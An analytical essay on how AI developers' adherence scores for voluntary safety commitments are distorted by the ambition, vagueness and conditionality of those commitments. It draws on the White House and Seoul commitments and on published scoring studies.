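# How the ambition of safety commitments distorts AI developers' adherence scores

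## How modest promises can produce a perfect adherence score

An adherence score measures how many of its safety commitments an AI developer has kept. A commitment is a developer's public statement that it will do, or refrain from doing, something for safety, such as testing a model for dangerous abilities before releasing it or guarding the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) against theft. The simplest score is the adherence rate, which is the number of commitments kept divided by the number scored. A developer that kept 12 out of 15 has a rate of 80%.

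*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives detailed adherence scores to 16 companies for commitments they had all made to the US government. The average was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%.

A developer's adherence score depends on what it promised as well as on what it did, and the developer usually has a say in both. A table of these scores therefore doesn't reliably rank companies by how seriously they take safety. Suppose one developer, Alder, makes four promises and keeps them all, while another, Birch, makes twenty and keeps sixteen. Alder scores 100% and Birch 80%, though Birch kept four times as many promises. Birch could also reach 100% by withdrawing the four promises it is failing to keep, without changing anything else.

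### What developers have promised

In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, agreed with the Biden White House on eight voluntary commitments. Eight more companies signed in September, and Apple followed in July 2024. According to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), the companies promised to test their systems before release, partly with independent experts; share information on risks; protect unreleased model weights; help outsiders find and report vulnerabilities; develop ways of marking AI-generated content; report publicly on what their systems can and cannot do; study the harms AI may do to society; and build AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change.

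Nobody set up a mechanism to check whether the companies kept the eight commitments. To assess this, Wang and colleagues divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and searched the companies' own publications up to the end of 2024. A company earned a point only if its documents showed that it had acted, so a company with a low score may have acted without publishing evidence of it.

At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, 16 companies from the US, China, the Middle East and elsewhere agreed to a further set of commitments, the UK government announced. They promised, in the extreme case, not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not sufficiently mitigate its risks. More organisations had joined by February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

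The Seoul signatories also promised to publish safety frameworks, which explain how a developer will assess and limit catastrophic risks from its models. *New voluntary commitments (AI Seoul Summit)*, a commentary on the agreement, called this more real than almost any other kind of commitment, but said people paid almost no attention to what the frameworks contained or whether companies followed them. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), twelve companies published or updated a framework in 2025.

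California's SB 53, which the governor signed in September 2025, requires the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework. According to Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025), in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*, the law does not specify what standards or methods a framework must contain, but it does require the company to follow whatever it has published. Under California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, a large developer that fails to comply with its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and only the state's Attorney General can sue for it. New York and Illinois have since enacted their own laws covering safety frameworks, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). To put its law into practice, California must decide, among other things, how detailed a framework should be (Ziosi and colleagues, *Trust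 but Verify*, 2026). Because a developer chooses the promises that the state may later fine it for breaking, it has a reason to draft them carefully.

AI developers keep making new safety pledges. In autumn 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" at the White House (유, 2026, *오픈AI·앤트로픽·메타, AI 안전도 '감사' 받는다*, in the Korean outlet Newsway). In December, several of the same companies signed the Dumfries House Principles, ten principles that a British foundation had drafted (LaCasse, *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*).

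### Why anyone would read adherence as a sign of safety culture

A safety culture is the set of shared priorities and habits that determine how an organisation treats safety when it conflicts with other goals. Outsiders can rarely observe it directly, for example in a meeting where one person asks for another month of testing and another points to a competitor's launch date. Accident investigators can reconstruct such meetings after an accident, but that is too late for the catastrophic risks that safety frameworks address.

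Outsiders can sometimes observe whether a developer keeps its promises, and they can do so before any disaster. It is also reasonable to link promise-keeping to culture. If a developer makes a promise at a calm moment and keeps it after a deadline or a rival makes it inconvenient, outsiders learn something about which of its goals gives way under pressure.

Keeping a promise is evidence of a developer's safety culture only if it was inconvenient to keep. A promise that never got in the way of anything doesn't show how the developer behaves under pressure, yet keeping it adds as much to the adherence rate as keeping one that delayed a launch by six months. Ambition, meaning how much a developer has committed to, is therefore a confound, because it can raise or lower the adherence rate without any change in the culture the rate is meant to measure. It may even reverse the ranking of developers,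 if those that care most about safety also promise the most.

### Four routes to a high score

A developer can score well without good safety practice if it promises little, makes vague promises, promises what it would do anyway, or makes promises that apply only under conditions that never arise.

A developer can earn a perfect adherence score by promising little if the scorer counts only the developer's own promises. A developer whose sole commitment is to publish a safety policy scores 100% on the day it publishes one. Committing to more can lower the score. Suppose a developer has kept *K* of its *N* commitments and is considering one more, which it expects to keep with probability *p*. Its expected rate becomes (*K* + *p*)/(*N* + 1), which is higher than *K*/*N* only if *p* is greater than *K*/*N*. A developer already at 100% therefore can't raise its score with a new promise, and it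 lowers its expected score if it isn't certain to keep that promise. Withdrawing promises can raise the score. Iowa Public Radio's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) covered a third-party review which found that the leading companies had quietly backed away from some safety protocols. A scorer who lists only the promises still in force would not count any of those retreats as a miss.

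Nobody can say what would breach a vague promise, so the scorer has to decide, and a lenient scorer will give a higher score. The White House signatories committed themselves to "protecting children", and Meta received the point for working with two child-protection organisations, although end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Wang and colleagues knew about the contradiction, but the wording gave them no better criterion, so they credited constructive steps even where a company also did something that undermined them. Vagueness does not always favour the developer, however. The same sentence of the White House text commits companies to "empowering trust and safety teams", which is hardly clearer, but only Google and Inflection got that point, because the scorers asked for evidence that the team had adequate resources or real authority.

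Some promises describe what the developer would do anyway. All 16 companies earned the point for reporting their models' capabilities, which Wang and colleagues attribute to market forces, since companies tell people what their products can do in order to sell them. When the first seven companies signed, *AI Firms Agree to Voluntary Guidelines* noted that they might already be following most of the list. The political scientists Downs, Rocke and Barsoom made the same point about treaties, which states may comply with because the treaties require little of them. Keeping such a promise is weak evidence of anything while the habit is easy to keep, though the promise may still hold a developer to a good habit once it becomes burdensome.

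Companies earn points on conditional commitments, which require action only if something happens, even when the condition is never met. Fourteen of the 16 companies got full marks for marking AI-generated audio and images, many of them because they made no audio or image models. That commitment had the highest average of the eight commitments, 92.2%. The average was still 83.9% among the eight companies that did make such models, so the score would have been high even without the automatic full marks. The July 2023 text had a larger loophole. It covered only models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", and if that frontier moves with the industry, a company that always stays a step behind the leader never has to do anything. In the September version, the comparison was with each company's own most advanced model.

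Conditional commitments can still be a good idea. AI Lab Watch, a website that rates AI developers on safety, recommends them because people who disagree about how dangerous a model will be can still agree on what to do if certain warning signs appear. Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) likewise presents them as a path towards a mature framework for reducing risk. Scorers make a mistake when they mark a conditional commitment as kept before its condition has been met.

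### Stein-Perlman's case against shaming

When someone suggested a public wall of shame for developers that backpedal on safety, Zach Stein-Perlman, who created AI Lab Watch, raised two objections. He said that shaming discourages developers from making non-trivial commitments worded so that outsiders could show a breach. He also thought that a developer that takes on real commitments and fails at a few is usually better than one that has promised nothing. He did think a careful communicator could allow for this.

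The objection about incentives follows almost directly from the arithmetic above, because a developer can protect its score by making fewer public commitments. That would lose some of the good that such commitments do. AI Lab Watch argues that when a developer announces a safety measure, it draws attention to the measure, becomes more likely to carry it out, gets credit for it and may prompt other developers to copy it.

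His other objection, that promise-breakers tend to be better than non-promisers, is an empirical judgement, and he gave no figures for it. The White House scores support it slightly, since the companies that were quicker to promise had better records. The seven that signed first averaged 69.0%, against 44.6% for the eight that signed in September. But Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signers' existing business practices fitted the commitments better, in which case much of their record may reflect promises that required little change.

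Shaming developers for broken promises also has some merit. If a developer faces no consequences for breaking a promise, it can promise a lot, collect the goodwill and forget about it. Ignoring breaches would therefore devalue the commitments Stein-Perlman wants to protect. A scorer has to keep counting breaches and also give credit for how much the developer promised.

Stein-Perlman doubts that even this is worth much effort. Clear violations worry him less than safety policies so weak, vague or opaque that a company can truthfully say it is complying while being unsafe. He concludes that tracking compliance is overrated compared with tracking how well a company is doing on safety. The person who had proposed the wall of shame then suggested a table with different colours for "never promised", "promised" and "done". Stein-Perlman called that progress, but replied that nearly all commitments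 are too weak or vague for it to help much, and that statements about the future are easy to make. His website, AI Lab Watch, reflects this view by keeping a page of developers' commitments that is not connected to its scorecard.

If he is right about nearly all commitments, even a carefully computed adherence rate will not be meaningful. But his claim is about particular texts, so readers can test it against each one.

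### Specificity, stringency and cost

Testing whether a perfect adherence score reflects modest promises means asking how ambitious each commitment is, and ambition has three parts. Specificity is how clearly the wording defines what would break the commitment. Stringency is how high a standard of safety practice the commitment sets, judged against an outside benchmark. Cost is what the developer gives up by keeping the commitment, compared with what it would have done anyway.

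A promise can be specific and take a lot of staff time without being stringent. Suppose a developer promises, "Before each release, 200 of our employees will each spend a 40-hour week trying out the model, and we will publish the total hours." This is highly specific, since 7,900 hours would be a breach and 8,000 would not. It also takes considerable staff time that would otherwise have gone into other work. But if the benchmark is a search by independent experts for biological and cyber risks, the promise falls far short, because it doesn't require anyone to look for those risks or to hold the model back after finding one.

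The 2023 White House commitments provide for red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its faults. Ee and O'Brien noted in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* that the commitments do not explicitly state how the results should affect the decision to release. As they are worded, a company could red-team a model, find something alarming, release the model unchanged and still have kept its promise to test.

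The same 200-employee promise would cost almost nothing for a developer that already runs such a trial to catch ordinary product bugs, even though its wording, specificity and stringency would be unchanged. A promise like "We will not release a model until it is safe" sets what sounds like a very high standard and might be very expensive to keep, but it isn't specific, because the developer decides what "safe" means.

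A scorer can spot vague promises by their low specificity ratings, and can spot promises to carry on as usual or promises that never come due by their low cost ratings. It is harder to use these ratings to spot a developer that promises little. A developer that made and kept a single precise, demanding and costly commitment would do well on all three ratings and have an adherence rate of 100%. The scorer would notice the problem only by asking what else the developer should have promised.

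## Choosing which commitments to score

A scorer first has to decide which commitments to include. Even a single decision that looks clerical can change a company's score by more than 20 percentage points.

### Own-promise lists and common lists

An own-promise list contains only what the developer promised. A common list contains the same safety actions for every developer, whether or not the developer promised them. Alder's 100% and Birch's 80% came from own-promise lists. If the scorer uses Birch's twenty promises as a common list, and Alder's four are among them, Birch stays at 80% and Alder falls to 20%, unless Alder also does some of the other sixteen things without having promised them.

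Scoring every developer against the same list removes the advantage of promising little, but it favours developers whose business resembles the one the list's author had in mind. For instance, a list with many items on guarding model weights suits a company that keeps its weights secret better than one that lets anyone download them.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced AI, uses a common list of criteria to score companies in its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026). Each company receives a letter grade based on six domains, including risk assessment and governance. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), Anthropic came first with a C+, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral all failed. Mistral, a French developer, was one of the sixteen original Seoul signatories, but DeepSeek, a Chinese developer,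 was not. Someone scoring only the Seoul promises could therefore fault Mistral but could not score DeepSeek.

A common list can also cover what developers promise instead of what they do. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) applied the same criteria to twelve developers' safety frameworks. A company that adopted every leading practice found among its peers would score 54%, three times the current median. But a developer could score well and then ignore its framework, so readers need to know whether a common list covers promises or conduct.

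Even a common list of conduct doesn't measure adherence. If one developer promised ten things and did five, and another promised nothing and did the same five, they would get the same score, though only the first broke any promises. The scorer also has to defend every item on a common list, while a developer can hardly object to being held to promises it wrote itself.

When several developers sign the same text, a scorer gets some of the benefits of both lists. Every item is a promise that every signatory made, so no signatory gains by having promised less than the others. The White House and Seoul commitments can both be scored this way.

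### Scoring the White House commitments

Wang and colleagues used between two and seven of their 30 indicators for each White House commitment, and quoted the passage of the text behind each indicator. Scoring 16 companies took 480 judgements. They collected the companies' model documentation, research papers, blog posts and policies, and used an AI search tool to look for anything they had missed. They ignored leaks, press reports and outside analysis. When an indicator concerned a particular model, they looked at the company's flagship, such as OpenAI's o1. Two researchers scored everything separately, and the whole team settled their disagreements, which arose in about one in four cases.

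The companies earned 256 of the 480 points, or 53.3%. OpenAI scored highest at 83.3%, followed by Anthropic at 80.0%, Google at 76.7% and Microsoft at 73.3%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, took the top six places and averaged 74.4%, compared with 40.7% for the other ten companies. Every company earned the point for joining a forum on safety standards, because all belonged to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute. No company earned the point for helping citizens understand the technology.

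These figures follow from the table of individual points in the latest full version of the paper, a preprint that Wang and colleagues revised on 24 September 2025. The preprint's text gives an average of 52.3% and puts Anthropic and Microsoft level with OpenAI, which doesn't match its table. The shorter version in conference proceedings gives an average of 54% in its abstract but 53.3% in its body.

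### Scoring the Seoul commitments

The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog non-profit, used a different design for its Seoul Commitment Tracker. The sixteen original signatories had promised to publish safety frameworks by the Paris AI summit, which opened on 10 February 2025, and the non-profit graded each of them after that deadline. Anthropic got the highest grade, a B-, and six companies got an F. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (ITU, 2025), from the United Nations agency for digital technology, summarised the tracker as finding that six companies had fully met the commitments, four had partly complied and six had fallen short.

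The letter grades measure more than adherence. Six companies fully met the commitments, yet none of them got an A, and The Midas Project criticised the risk thresholds in all the frameworks as vague and incomplete. The counts of six, four and six are a better measure of adherence alone.

The tracker covers every signatory, so a company that published nothing gets a failing grade instead of dropping out. A scorer could easily have counted only the promises in published frameworks, which would have left a company without a framework with no promises to break. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, later listed twelve companies with published policies. Six of the original Seoul signatories are not among them: IBM, Inflection, Mistral, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. These are probably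 the six companies that the tracker gave an F.

The tracker covers only companies that signed. It therefore lists Mistral as having failed to keep its promise but omits DeepSeek, which had not even promised to publish a framework. A scorer can reduce this advantage of not signing by adding the other major developers to the table and marking them "did not promise".

The tracker's published totals describe February 2025, and some of the underlying facts have since changed. The Midas Project planned to keep the tracker up to date and was still following xAI that May. xAI had published a draft framework in February and then missed its own deadline for a final one, as Wiggers (2025) reported in *xAI’s promised safety report is MIA*. METR has since added xAI's framework to its list.

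### Splitting a compound promise

Most commitments contain several promises, and a scorer who splits a commitment into more parts usually gives it more weight. In the White House scores, public reporting has seven indicators and makes up 23% of the total, while rewarding outsiders for finding faults has two and makes up 7%. If the eight commitments counted equally, each would make up 12.5%. Google scores higher than Microsoft when each indicator counts equally, but Microsoft scores slightly higher when each commitment does.

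A stricter scorer could count a commitment as kept only if the company satisfied all of its parts. Under this rule, the points that Wang and colleagues awarded give an average score of 19% instead of 53%, and Anthropic overtakes OpenAI.

| Company | Each indicator counts equally | Each commitment counts equally | Commitments with every indicator satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | 85% | 4 of 8 |
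| Anthropic | 80% | 77% | 5 of 8 |
| Google | 77% | 72% | 2 of 8 |
| Microsoft | 73% | 74% | 2 of 8 |
| Palantir | 47% | 44% | 2 of 8 |

Giving partial credit for each part of a promise favours companies that do the easy parts of many promises, while an all-or-nothing rule favours companies whose promises are short. If a developer has a 90% chance of carrying out each part of a promise, and the chances are independent, it will keep a two-part promise in full 81% of the time (0.9²) but a seven-part promise only 48% of the time (0.9⁷). The all-or-nothing rule therefore penalises developers for spelling out their promises in more detail. Partial credit is usually better for this reason, though a scorer should still report which promises a company kept in full.

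Scorers need to take care with commitments that contain the word "or". In the White House text, companies commit to setting up bounties, contests or prizes for people who report weaknesses in their systems, "or to include AI systems in their existing bug bounty programs". A company can satisfy this commitment by doing either, but Wang and colleagues made each option a separate indicator. Adobe extended its existing bounty programme to cover its AI image generator and got one point out of two. Amazon, Google, Meta and Inflection also got one point. If one option were enough, eight companies would pass and the average for this commitment would rise from 34% to 50%. Google would also tie with Anthropic overall, with 23 points each out of 29.

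A scorer should split a promise where the text says "and", but not where it says "or". It also helps to look for indicators that depend on each other. The White House commitment on red-teaming has one indicator for internal testing, one for external testing and one for covering all the listed risks. A company that does no red-teaming fails all three, so it loses three points for a single omission.

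### Choosing a version of a revised policy

Developers often revise their safety frameworks. METR lists twelve frameworks, including version 2.2 of Anthropic's, which the company revised again in 2026, and version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's. Some revisions are improvements, but others weaken earlier promises.

If the scorer uses the policy version in force on the day of scoring, developers that have dropped promises benefit. If the scorer instead uses the strongest version each developer ever published, a developer that started with an ambitious policy and later replaced part of it for good reasons would keep losing points for years, while a rival that waited before promising anything would lose none.

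It is fairer to judge each action by the version of the policy in force when the developer acted. If a developer released a model in March without a test that its policy then required, deleting the requirement in June doesn't undo the breach. But this rule doesn't count withdrawals, because a developer that deletes a promise in June can't break it in July. A scorer should report withdrawn promises next to the adherence rate, for example "16 kept out of 16, 4 withdrawn". If a developer withdraws a promise just before it falls due, the scorer can reasonably count it as a miss.

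The Seoul commitments, as published by the UK government, allow signatories' approaches to "evolve in the future" but require signatories to explain the changes and their reasons publicly. A signatory that quietly weakens its framework therefore breaks a Seoul commitment. If it explains the change openly, it may not break one, and only a separate record of withdrawals would capture the weakening.

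Drafts and late deliveries are similarly hard to score. xAI released a draft framework in February 2025, missed a deadline in May and published a framework later. Marking the commitment only as kept or broken would hide either the delay or the eventual publication. A scorer could use "kept late" as a separate result, or give partial credit and state how much.

The cut-off date can favour some developers too. Wang and colleagues' cut-off at the end of 2024 gave the 2023 signatories at least 15 months to act and publish. Apple, which signed in July 2024 and came last, had about five months. A fairer comparison would give every company the same amount of time after signing, although much of Apple's gap might remain.

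### Commitments that do not apply

Some promises concern products that a developer doesn't make. A scorer can count such a promise as kept, count it as missed or leave it out. For the White House commitment on marking AI-generated audio and images, the scorers automatically gave full marks to companies that had no models for generating either, and the average was 92.2%. Leaving those companies out lowers the average to 83.9%, and counting them as failing would lower it to about 42%. These figures assume that the commitment applied to eight companies, as in the conference version by Wang and colleagues, which corrects the preprint's count of seven.

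Automatic passes help companies with a narrow range of products. Palantir, which sells data-analysis software, got seven of its fourteen points this way. Four were for marking content and three for protecting model weights, since Wang and colleagues knew of no frontier model it had developed. Its score is 47% with the automatic points, 30% without those seven indicators (7 points out of 23), and 23% if they count as misses. The automatic points also give Palantir the only perfect score for protecting model weights and raise the average on that commitment from 16.7% to 22.9%.

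Anthropic got four automatic points because its models didn't produce audio or images. Without those indicators, its score would drop from 80.0% to 76.9%, almost the same as Google's 76.7%.

Leaving inapplicable promises out is the best of the three options, because a company then neither gains nor loses points for something it doesn't make. The scorer should show the number of promises next to the percentage, because readers can learn much less from a score of 100% based on two promises than from one based on thirty.

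The scorer also needs to decide which promises apply before looking at the results, since a developer has an interest in arguing that few do. The Seoul commitments cover "frontier" models, which the Montreal AI Ethics Institute says must "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". This leaves developers room to argue that a model isn't covered, much as the July 2023 White House text does. Wang and colleagues avoided this argument by naming one flagship model or system for each company, though they acknowledged that the commitments might cover other models as well.

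### Commitments whose condition has not arisen

Seoul signatories promised to hold back any model whose risks they couldn't sufficiently reduce. A signatory that has never had such a model has neither kept nor broken this promise. The scorer should mark a conditional commitment like this one "not yet due" and leave it out of the adherence rate.

Giving credit for a commitment whose condition has not been met would favour developers that set their conditions very high. A developer that promises to pause when its model can help a novice build a biological weapon may have to pause soon. One that promises to pause only when its model can do so "with near-certain success" may never have to, and would receive credit every year.

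A conditional promise usually also requires the developer to check now whether the condition has been met. A developer that promises to pause if its model can help someone build a weapon will never learn that it should pause if it never tests for that ability. The scorer can score the testing, which is already due, separately from the pause, which is due only if the condition is met. If the developer has not tested, it should lose the point for testing, and the scorer should mark the pause as "unknown" instead of "not yet due".

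### Commitments that outsiders cannot check

Wang and colleagues counted only published evidence, so their scores favour companies that publish a lot about themselves. Anthropic earned the point for detecting insider threats because its safety framework indicated that it had a programme to do so. The scorers found no evidence of such a programme at OpenAI and did not give it the point, though it may have had one. Companies have good reasons to keep some security measures secret, and apart from the commitment on public reporting, they had not promised to publish proof.

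The method can also score companies too highly. A company that describes a safety measure gets the point whether or not the measure works, and a press report that contradicts the description doesn't count. Wang and colleagues accepted this because it treats companies alike. Each company controls its own score through what it chooses to publish.

Adobe's record shows how wide the uncertainty can be. It earned 11 of the 30 points. For ten of the 19 it missed, the scorers wrote only that they had found no relevant evidence. Three of those ten concern public reporting, where failing to publish is itself the breach. Adobe might have done the other seven, such as limiting access to model weights, without telling anyone. Its true score could therefore be anywhere from 37% (11 out of 30) to 60% (18 out of 30), even if every other judgement is correct.

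A scorer can report each company's adherence rate as a range. If a company kept *K* of its *N* scored promises and *U* others can't be checked, its rate lies between *K*/*N* and (*K* + *U*)/*N*. The scorer should leave promises that don't apply out of *N* but keep those that nobody can check. Excluding the uncheckable ones would let a developer raise its score by withholding information about the promises it was breaking.

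### A grid of actions and developers

The three-colour table suggested to Stein-Perlman would have one row for each action that developers ought to take and one column for each developer. Five rows for Alder and Birch might look like this:

| Action | Alder | Birch |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | Done | Done |
| Test models for dangerous abilities before release | Not promised | Done |
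| Let outside experts test models before release | Not promised | Done |
| Pay outsiders who report faults | Not promised | Promised |
| Limit which staff can access model weights | Not promised | Promised |

On these five rows, Alder has an adherence rate of 100% and Birch has 60%, but the grid shows that Birch both promised more and did more. Every company is compared against the same list, so readers can see which promises Alder never made. Companies that have signed nothing can have a column too.

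Three states are not quite enough to score adherence. "Promised" covers both broken promises and promises that are not yet due, and "done" doesn't show whether the developer had promised the action beforehand. A scorer would need to record the promise and the action separately, and add marks for "withdrawn", "not yet due" and "cannot check". The grid would then be harder to read, but still shorter than the policies it is based on.

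The weak and vague wording that Stein-Perlman objected to is a more serious problem. He added that developers' commitments aren't standardised, which makes it hard to compare them in the same row of a grid. The framework that Meta published in February 2025 offers security protections "insofar as is technically feasible and commercially practicable". Google's framework, from the same month, says that its adoption of the measures "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols". A grid could mark both companies as having promised to protect their model weights, even though Meta could cite commercial reasons for not doing so and Google could cite its competitors' failure to adopt similar protocols.

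His objection is much stronger against the "promised" cells than against the "done" cells. If the scorer writes each row as a definite action, such as "limits access to model weights to staff who need it", whether a developer does it doesn't depend on how the developer worded its policy. For the "promised" cells, the scorer could require wording that would let an outsider show a breach, and treat anything looser as "not promised", so that developers couldn't fill a column with vague assurances. If Stein-Perlman is right about most commitments, few cells would still count as "promised" under this rule.

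## Rating how specific a commitment is

To rate how specific a commitment is, a scorer can imagine giving two well-informed outsiders a complete record of what the developer did. The commitment is specific if they would agree on whether the developer broke it, and vague if they could reach opposite conclusions.

The imaginary record has to be complete because vagueness and secrecy are separate problems. The White House signatories promised to limit access to model weights "to those whose job function requires it". Outsiders can't tell whether a company kept this promise because they can't see the access logs, but two people who did see the logs would probably agree on whether it had.

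The same companies promised to "work toward information sharing among companies and governments" about safety risks. Meta claimed to have done this by publishing material on what its models can and cannot do. Wang and colleagues gave points only for sharing that went beyond public disclosure. Nobody disputed what Meta had published, and both readings are plausible, so this promise fails the test.

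### Six elements of a specific commitment

Wang and colleagues recommend that a commitment state its goal and the evidence that would show a company had met it. A scorer can find a commitment's weak spots more easily by checking six elements. The table shows this check for the White House promise of "protecting children" and for a promise by G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates, to have "annual external audits to verify compliance with the Framework".

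| Element | "Protecting children" | G42's annual audits |
|---|---|---|
| Actor: who must act? | Clear: each signatory | Clear: G42, using an outside auditor |
| Action: what must they do? | Open: filtering abusive images and monitoring young users could both count | Clear: have its compliance with its framework audited |
| Threshold: how much is enough? | Open | Partly clear: one audit a year, of unstated depth |
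| Deadline: by when? | Partly clear: companies started "immediately", with no date for any result | Clear: every year |
| Evidence: what would show it? | Open | Partly clear: an audit produces findings, but G42 doesn't promise here to publish them |
| Exceptions: when may they not act? | Partly clear: none listed, but companies commit only "generally" | Clear: none stated |

Adding up the six answers would be a mistake, because one unspecified element can make the others useless. "Protecting children" identifies its actor as clearly as G42's promise does, but this doesn't help because it doesn't specify what the actor has to do.

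A scorer can instead use the elements to choose between three ratings. A commitment rates high if the two outsiders would argue only over far-fetched cases, medium if they would argue over borderline ones, and low if they would be sure of a breach only when the developer had done nothing. G42's promise rates high because a year without any audit is plainly a breach, though the outsiders might argue over whether a very quick review counts as an audit. "Protecting children" rates low because almost any large company can point to something it has done for children.

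### What to do with unclear cases

Suppose a developer has made 20 promises. It has clearly kept nine and clearly broken three, and the other eight are too vague to judge. Its adherence rate is 85% if the scorer counts the vague ones as kept, 45% if the scorer counts them as broken, and 75% if the scorer leaves them out.

These rules also give the developer different reasons to be vague. The table shows what happens if it rewrites one more promise so that nobody can judge it.

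| Treatment of vague promises | Now | After blurring a broken promise | After blurring a kept promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as kept | 85% (17/20) | 90% (18/20) | 85% (17/20) |
| Count as broken | 45% (9/20) | 45% (9/20) | 40% (8/20) |
| Leave out | 75% (9/12) | 82% (9/11) | 73% (8/11) |

Leaving vague promises out of the score rewards a developer for being vague about the promises it expects to break. Only the strict rule removes that reward, but it counts eight promises as broken when nobody can show that they were. A scorer can avoid this problem by calling the 45% "the share of promises shown to be kept" and reporting beside it that nine were kept, three were broken, and eight were too vague to judge.

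In the White House scores, the criteria the scorers added mattered more than how vague the commitments were. Wang and colleagues took four indicators from the sentence that mentions protecting children. They were lenient about protecting children but strict about empowering trust and safety teams. Companies earned 35 of the 64 points on the four indicators, or 55%, which is close to their 53% overall. Giving every company all four points would raise the overall average to 59%, and giving every company zero would lower it to 46%.

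OpenAI's one-point lead over Anthropic at the top of the ranking comes entirely from how the scorers read the same sentence, which Wang and colleagues chose as their clearest example of vagueness. Outside those four indicators, the two companies each earned 22 out of 26 points.

### Using disagreement between scorers

Instead of imagining the two outsiders, a scorer can have two people score the same companies separately. Their disagreements are a sign of vague wording. The two researchers who scored the White House commitments initially agreed on 363 of 480 judgements, or 75.6%.

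That figure flatters them, because two people who flipped coins would agree about half the time. Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic for agreement between two raters, corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. If each scorer awarded about half of the points, which fits the final average of 53%, then by chance both would award a given point 25% of the time (0.5 × 0.5) and both would withhold it another 25% of the time. Chance agreement would therefore be 50%, which makes kappa (0.756 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5), or about 0.51.

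By chance, the scorers would agree 240 times out of 480. They agreed 363 times, which is 123 more than chance, or 51% of the remaining 240 (a kappa of 0.51). This result hardly depends on the assumption about what share of the points each scorer awarded. If one had awarded 60% and the other 45%, kappa would be 0.52.

Wang and colleagues describe the agreement as substantial, but by a common rule of thumb, a kappa between 0.41 and 0.60 is only moderate, and "substantial" starts at 0.61.

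Wang and colleagues attribute the disagreement both to ambiguous wording and to differences in how much detail companies published. To isolate the effect of the wording, a scorer can give both raters the same short invented cases, such as "the company donated to a child-safety charity and changed nothing in its products", and ask whether each breaches the commitment. Both raters then have the same facts, so any disagreement must come from the wording.

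The raters should do this before anyone writes detailed criteria. Wang and colleagues refined their criteria as disagreements came up. This is good practice for scoring, but it hides vagueness, because two raters can agree perfectly about a vague promise once they share a rule that one of them made up.

Kappa also becomes erratic when nearly every company passes. Suppose two scorers each pass 15 of 16 companies but fail different ones. They agree on 14 of the 16, or 87.5%, but the agreement expected by chance is 88.3%, so kappa is slightly below zero. For a single commitment, reporting the number of disagreements is safer.

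### "May consider" and "as appropriate"

When scorers disagree about a safety framework, the cause is often a phrase that leaves the developer free to choose, though the disagreement alone doesn't show which phrase. SaferAI's *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* found that most of the twelve developers it evaluated use phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major actions such as pausing development. It gave such wording lower scores than firm commitments.

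Two developers revised their frameworks while SaferAI was studying them, and the changes show how each element can become less precise. Google DeepMind's version 2.0 named three internal councils, which version 3.0 replaced with an "appropriate governance function". Version 2.0 set one threshold at AI that substantially speeds up AI research, "e.g. 2x", compared with 2020–2024 rates. Version 3.0 uses "historical rates" for the comparison and gives no number. The company had also written that its safety case, a structured argument that a model is safe enough, "will be updated" through further testing. In version 3.0, the safety case "may be updated if deemed necessary".

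xAI's draft of February 2025 promised to notify law enforcement "immediately" in certain situations, while its August version has "we may notify". The draft also committed xAI to having outsiders test its safeguards, and the August version doesn't.

SaferAI points out that such edits may reflect learning, and that a company can loosen its public wording without changing what it does internally. Either way, the later versions are less specific, because outsiders would find it harder to show that a company had broken them.

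Counting words like "may" by computer is quick but unreliable. Anthropic promises a process through which its staff "may anonymously notify" a senior officer of breaches. Here "may" gives staff a right, and Anthropic's duty to maintain the process is firm. Words like "must" and "should" can mislead too. *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (2026) describes a measure of how often such words fail to point to actionable advice. Earlier researchers applied it to 15 information-security policies and got 0.669, which suggests that about two-thirds of those words did not point to anything the reader could act on.

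### Does OpenAI's framework guarantee anything?

A scorer who rates each promise separately can miss a clause elsewhere in the document that lets the developer set the promise aside. Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, looked for such clauses in OpenAI's April 2025 safety framework. They used affordance theory, which studies what an object makes possible, and for whom. They asked whether each clause allows, encourages, requests or demands an action. A demand is the strongest because nobody can work around it.

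They concluded that the framework requests tests for a few dangers, including help with biological weapons and cyberattacks, but does not require any. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, and OpenAI's leadership (the CEO or someone the CEO picks) "can approve or reject" its recommendations. Leadership can also make decisions without the group. A board committee oversees these decisions, and the board "may reverse a decision" but is not required to.

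The override is the strongest part of their case. If the CEO may reject any recommended safeguard, going without one breaks no promise, however precisely the framework describes it. California can fine a developer for not following its own framework, but a CEO who used this clause would be following the framework. A scorer should therefore look for overrides first and list them as exceptions to every promise they affect.

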